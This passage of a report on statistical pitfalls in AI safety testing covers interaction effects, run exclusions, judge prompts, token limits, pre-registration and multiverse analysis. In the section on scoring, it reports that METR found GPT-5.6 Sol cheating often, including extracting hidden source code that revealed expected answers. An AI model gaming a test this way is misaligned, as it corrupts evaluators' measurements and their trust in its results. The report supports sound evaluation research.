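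The problem is smaller when effects are large and measurements are precise. An interaction of 32 points, like the one Xie and colleagues found between two agent skills, would probably appear in most reasonable analyses. Forking paths are more likely to create or hide an interaction of 10 points estimated from 100 runs in each setting.

### Scoring and excluding runs

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

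| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating wasn't neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

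An exclusion rule can also create an interaction. Suppose testers make 1,000 runs in each of the four settings. They see harm in 10% of runs with neither element, 20% with only one and 30% with both, so there is no additive interaction. But 250 of the runs with both elements stopped because of a software error before any harm occurred. If the testers exclude those runs, the rate with both elements rises to 300 out of 750, or 40%, and the interaction becomes 10 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.0002.

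If the errors stopped runs at random, the testers should exclude those runs, and keeping them would hide a real interaction. If the errors stopped only runs that would have been harmless anyway, excluding them creates a false interaction. The p-value can't distinguish these cases, so the testers have to find out why the runs stopped.

The instructions given to an automated judge are another analysis choice. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one language model judge them under 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions while keeping the same structure and framing changed that share by up to 20.1 percentage points. Zhang had no human verdicts to compare against, so could not say which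 version was most accurate.

The rate varied much more for some types of harm than for others. Averaged over the models, it varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests, but by only 3.5 for cybercrime and 4.3 for chemical and biological harms. Wording may therefore matter less for the harms that worry safety testers most.

A biased judge does not always distort an interaction. If it adds the same number of points in all four settings, the additive interaction stays the same. If it misses half of all harms, the additive interaction halves but the multiplicative one doesn't change. The greater danger is a judge whose errors depend on which elements are present. For instance, it might overlook leaks in long transcripts, and agents with both tools might produce the longest ones. Zhang's judge ranked two models differently depending on its instructions. With one set, GLM-5 looked more harmful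 than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (7.9% against 5.8%), but with another it looked less harmful (15.0% against 16.8%).

A model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same answers, even with the same instructions. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with identical instructions. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the verdict, which could be a win for either model or a tie, changed for 21.2% of prompts. Testers who repeat the judging only for surprising runs can therefore shift the results unintentionally.

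### Compute limits

Low compute limits are more likely to hide a danger than to make one appear where none exists. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the length of cyber task that the most capable models complete 80% of the time. This rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber challenges were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed a longer simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

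A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that would take a person longer also take an agent more tokens. An attack that uses two tools will often take more steps than one that uses either alone, so a limit is more likely to cut it off. In the invented table of harm rates for reading files and sending data, the joint rate is 40% and the additive prediction is 30%. If a low limit stops a quarter of the harmful runs with both elements before they finish, and no other runs, the joint rate falls to 30% and the interaction disappears.

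The limit also affects comparisons between models, because newer models gain more from extra compute. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On a benchmark of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. Testers can check whether the limit is affecting their results by raising it until the results stop changing.

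### A null result and a later estimate

Researchers can also reach different conclusions from one well-run experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet, and over eight weeks they attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

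The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%; p = 0.759). After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pooled evidence across tasks. In that model, language models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

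The two results are compatible. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main test could have missed a large effect, and the later interval includes both a modest harm and a substantial benefit. But someone could quote the first result to reassure the public or the second to raise an alarm.

The choice of participants also affected whether a result fell below the 0.05 threshold. For growing cells, one of the individual tasks, the p-value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Even the lower value would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks tested. Readers can see all this because Hong and colleagues reported results for both groups and said which analyses they had added later.

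### Interactions that replicated and were still doubtful

Strict thresholds give little protection against false findings if the test itself is wrong. In 2014, Gibran Hemani and colleagues published a search for pairs of genetic variants that interact to change how active a gene is. They tested every pair of 528,509 variants against the activity of 7,339 genes in 846 people. They ran about a quadrillion tests and accepted only p-values below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. They found 501 interactions, and 30 of these replicated in two other data sets after a Bonferroni correction.

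Another group then found many of the same interactions in new data, but most of them shrank substantially when the group accounted for single variants that the original study had not measured. Suppose an unmeasured variant, C, makes a gene more active by itself and occurs mainly in people who have both variants A and B. A and B together predict C well, though neither does alone. A model that includes only A and B will therefore show an interaction between them, even though only C affects the gene's activity.

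This could not explain pairs on different chromosomes, which made up most of the 501. Hemani, Powell and colleagues (2021) identified a second problem in *Phantom epistasis between unlinked loci*. If a variant with a large effect is measured imperfectly, the remaining variation doesn't follow the pattern the standard test assumes, so the test can produce too many small p-values. A wide search with a strict threshold then tends to pick out the places where this distortion is greatest.

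The authors retracted the original paper in August 2021. In *Retraction Note* (2021), Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues question whether the interactions came from biology or from inflated statistics, but don't claim to have disproved them all. In their simulations, false interactions rarely replicated at the strict level that 30 of the originals had met. All 14 authors accepted the new interpretation, but one, Greg Gibson, opposed the retraction. He argued that it could discourage scientists from correcting their own work, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021).

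AI testers have an advantage over geneticists because they can switch elements on and off at random, which makes anything they haven't measured about equally common in all four settings. This doesn't hold for logs from agents in use, where the elements weren't switched at random. If people who install both a browser and a calendar tool also tend to give their agents administrator rights, the rights alone could make the two tools appear to interact.

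Even when an experiment is randomized, testers can analyze it with the wrong model of chance. In the earlier example of ten prompts written from each template, the similarity between prompts raised the variance by a factor of 1.9. The table shows how false alarms change if each setting has its own templates and the testers treat all the runs as independent.

| Threshold | Intended false alarms per 780 harmless pairs | Actual false alarms | Ratio |
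|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39 | 121 | 3 |
| 0.000064 (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 2.9 | 58 |

The stricter threshold still produces far fewer false alarms, but it misses its target rate by a much larger factor. Testers who rely on it would badly misjudge how trustworthy their findings are.

### Pre-registration

Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that such experiments especially need it, because another trial takes only seconds and costs pennies. To show how much freedom researchers have, she tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could even pick three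 models that agreed and present their agreement as a check on the result.

Researchers using Vaccaro's template give the exact model versions, the full text of the prompts, and the rules for scoring, retries and exclusions. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have chosen it because it gave the expected result.

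In an adaptive search, testers can't list in advance every pair they will want to follow up, but they can register the rule for choosing the next test, preferably as code. With e-values, they can also change the analysis after one batch of runs, as long as they fix the new one before the next batch, just as they must fix prior weights before seeing the outcomes. If they do change it, a large combined e-value shows only that there is an interaction under at least one of the analyses they used.

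Registration also preserves bad choices in the plan. Registering the 2014 genetics test would not have corrected its statistics, and a test with a registered limit of 2.5 million tokens would still miss attacks that need 30 million. Testers need permission to depart from the plan when they discover such a mistake, as long as they also report the planned analysis.

### Multiverse reporting

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many reasonable analyses and report all the results. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) describes one in which nine decisions led to 3,072 analyses of a published data set. Only six reproduced the original findings. That suggests the findings were fragile, but the count also depends on which alternatives the researchers considered reasonable.

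Testers can do all 72 analyses of a pair of AI elements with one set of runs. They use the highest compute limit, then work out what they would have seen if each run had stopped earlier. This fails if the agent knows its limit and plans around it. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens may use up to 20 times as many tokens as one with a limit of 2.5 million. At the usual 2,040 runs, one pair could take about 100 billion tokens instead of 5 billion, so an adaptive search with a fixed budget would cover fewer pairs.

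Deciding what to do with 72 answers is harder. Requiring them all to agree would cut the power from 80% to about 40% in the earlier example. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects, and that multiverses built by AI could make it easier to pick a desired result. A developer could hide a danger by adding analyses with low compute limits, then reporting that most analyses found nothing.

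Yorke recommends choosing a small set of alternatives in advance and repeating each one unchanged to show how much its results vary between runs. This combines pre-registration with a multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a text-analysis study that took this approach and recorded 36 cases in which one model failed completely. Published studies rarely mention such failures.

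Testers also shouldn't judge whether an interaction exists by counting how many of the 72 results show one. The additive and multiplicative scales measure different kinds of interaction, and an analysis that stops agents too early is worse than one that doesn't. If an interaction appears only at high compute limits, testers should investigate long runs rather than call the evidence mixed.

### Fresh data and outside analysts

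The retest in the two-stage search described earlier, at 5,400 runs per pair, deals with forking paths more directly. Testers can explore the first set of runs however they like, as long as they choose one analysis before the retest. If they can't settle on one, they can test several and correct for the number tested. Keeping 90% power then takes about 6,200 runs for three analyses and about 8,200 for all 72.

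The first stage still has to let the dangerous pairs through. It is better to screen with one sensitive analysis, such as one with a high compute limit and a broad definition of harm, and leave the stricter definitions for the retest. If testers instead kept a pair whenever any of the 72 analyses had a p-value below 0.20, about 80% of harmless pairs would pass, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between analyses, and the screen would save very little testing.

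Fresh data can't correct a flaw that both stages share, as the 30 replicated genetic interactions showed. The retest should therefore change part of the test setup, for example by using new prompt templates and having people check the judge's verdicts. Changing the setup makes a failure to replicate harder to interpret, because the effect might depend on the original prompts.

Outside analysts can notice choices that the testers never thought of. In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, many teams analysed the same data. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that the choices the researchers identified explained 2.6% of the variation in the teams' results and left 95.2% unexplained. A list of 72 analyses may therefore leave out most of what makes testers disagree.

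AI agents could do some of this work cheaply. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents different personas and had them analyse a data set on immigration that 42 human teams had also studied. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the results of human teams with different ideologies. The paper also proposes an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If 4 out of 100 sampled analyses did so, the m-value would be 0.04. But agents can also search the sampled analyses for the most convenient one, so somebody has to keep a record of every analysis they run.

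An adaptive search would have to pause while human analysts worked, or the analysts could review only its final findings. They would also need the complete log of what the search tried, because the pairs it tested most are those that looked dangerous early on. Developers may restrict what outsiders can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
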